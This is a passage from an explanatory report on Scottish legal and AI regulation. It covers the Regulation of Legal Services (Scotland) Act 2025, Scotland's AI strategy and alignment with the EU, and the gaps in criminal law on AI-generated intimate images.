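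The SLCC hoped that a planned reform of legal regulation would become a model for regulating AI in other Scottish markets. The Scottish Government introduced its bill on 20 April 2023, three weeks into the white paper consultation, and debate soon turned to ministers' powers. The Society had wanted new legislation for years, but this bill would have let Scottish ministers intervene directly in the regulation of lawyers. Scottish Legal News' *Law Society hits out at Scottish government over bill* reports the Society's warning that the proposals were unlike anything in other western democracies and could drive business away from Scotland. The Law Society of Scotland's *Supplementary submission to the House of Lords Constitution Committee* (2025) still cites the bill as introduced as a risk to the rule of law.

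MSPs passed the bill in May 2025, after the government had dropped the disputed powers or transferred them to the Lord President, Scotland's most senior judge. The Regulation of Legal Services (Scotland) Act 2025 keeps the Society as the regulator of solicitors and gives its regulatory committee more independence. It also extends regulation from individual solicitors to legal businesses and restricts the use of the title "lawyer". The Act is not specifically about AI, but the bill as introduced would have let the complaints body deal with unregulated providers and keep a voluntary register of them, which might help someone who bought an AI-written will if the seller cooperated.

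The dispute shows how strongly the Society objects to ministers controlling lawyers, who sometimes have to act against the government. The Society might well have accepted a duty to consider principles written by UK ministers, which would have been a far milder intervention. The Aberdeen wording, "must follow", would have been closer to what it opposed.

### Scotland's own plans

Lochhead commissioned an independent review of AI in June 2023. The Scottish AI Alliance (2024) explains that people had become concerned that AI use might outpace regulation. A new strategy followed in March 2026 and runs to 2031. According to Gibson and colleagues, the Scottish Government proposes to review regulation in devolved areas and to seek closer alignment with the EU's approach. A national programme, AI Scotland, leads the work.

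A 2021 Act lets Scottish ministers keep devolved law in step with EU law. They could not use this power to copy the whole of the EU's AI Act, because much of that Act regulates products, and product standards are reserved. They have more freedom over how Scottish public bodies buy and use AI. The Scottish AI Alliance had earlier looked at setting minimum standards through public contracts and had launched a public register of AI systems. The Law Society of Scotland's *Constitutional law* page lists an April 2026 response to a House of Lords inquiry into "dynamic alignment", which means updating domestic law as EU law changes.

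Closer alignment may not require much new law. In *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, the Scottish Government's response to the Commission's 2020 proposals, ministers agreed that governments should first check whether existing law could deal with AI, then consider adapting it, and only then consider new legislation. The UK government's 2023 white paper took much the same approach.

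The Scottish Parliament has more freedom to legislate in criminal law. The Abusive Behaviour and Sexual Harm (Scotland) Act 2016 makes it an offence to share, or threaten to share, an intimate photograph or film of someone without their consent. As passed, the Act covers an altered picture only if a camera captured the original, so it probably does not cover an image that a program generated from scratch. It also does not cover making an image without sharing or threatening to share it. Westminster made it a crime to create such images of adults in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but only for England and Wales.

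In 2026, the Society made a submission to MSPs on AI-generated intimate images. The Scottish Parliament can decide whether to punish people who make or share them. It has much less power over the companies whose apps produce the images or whose websites host them, because internet services are a reserved matter.
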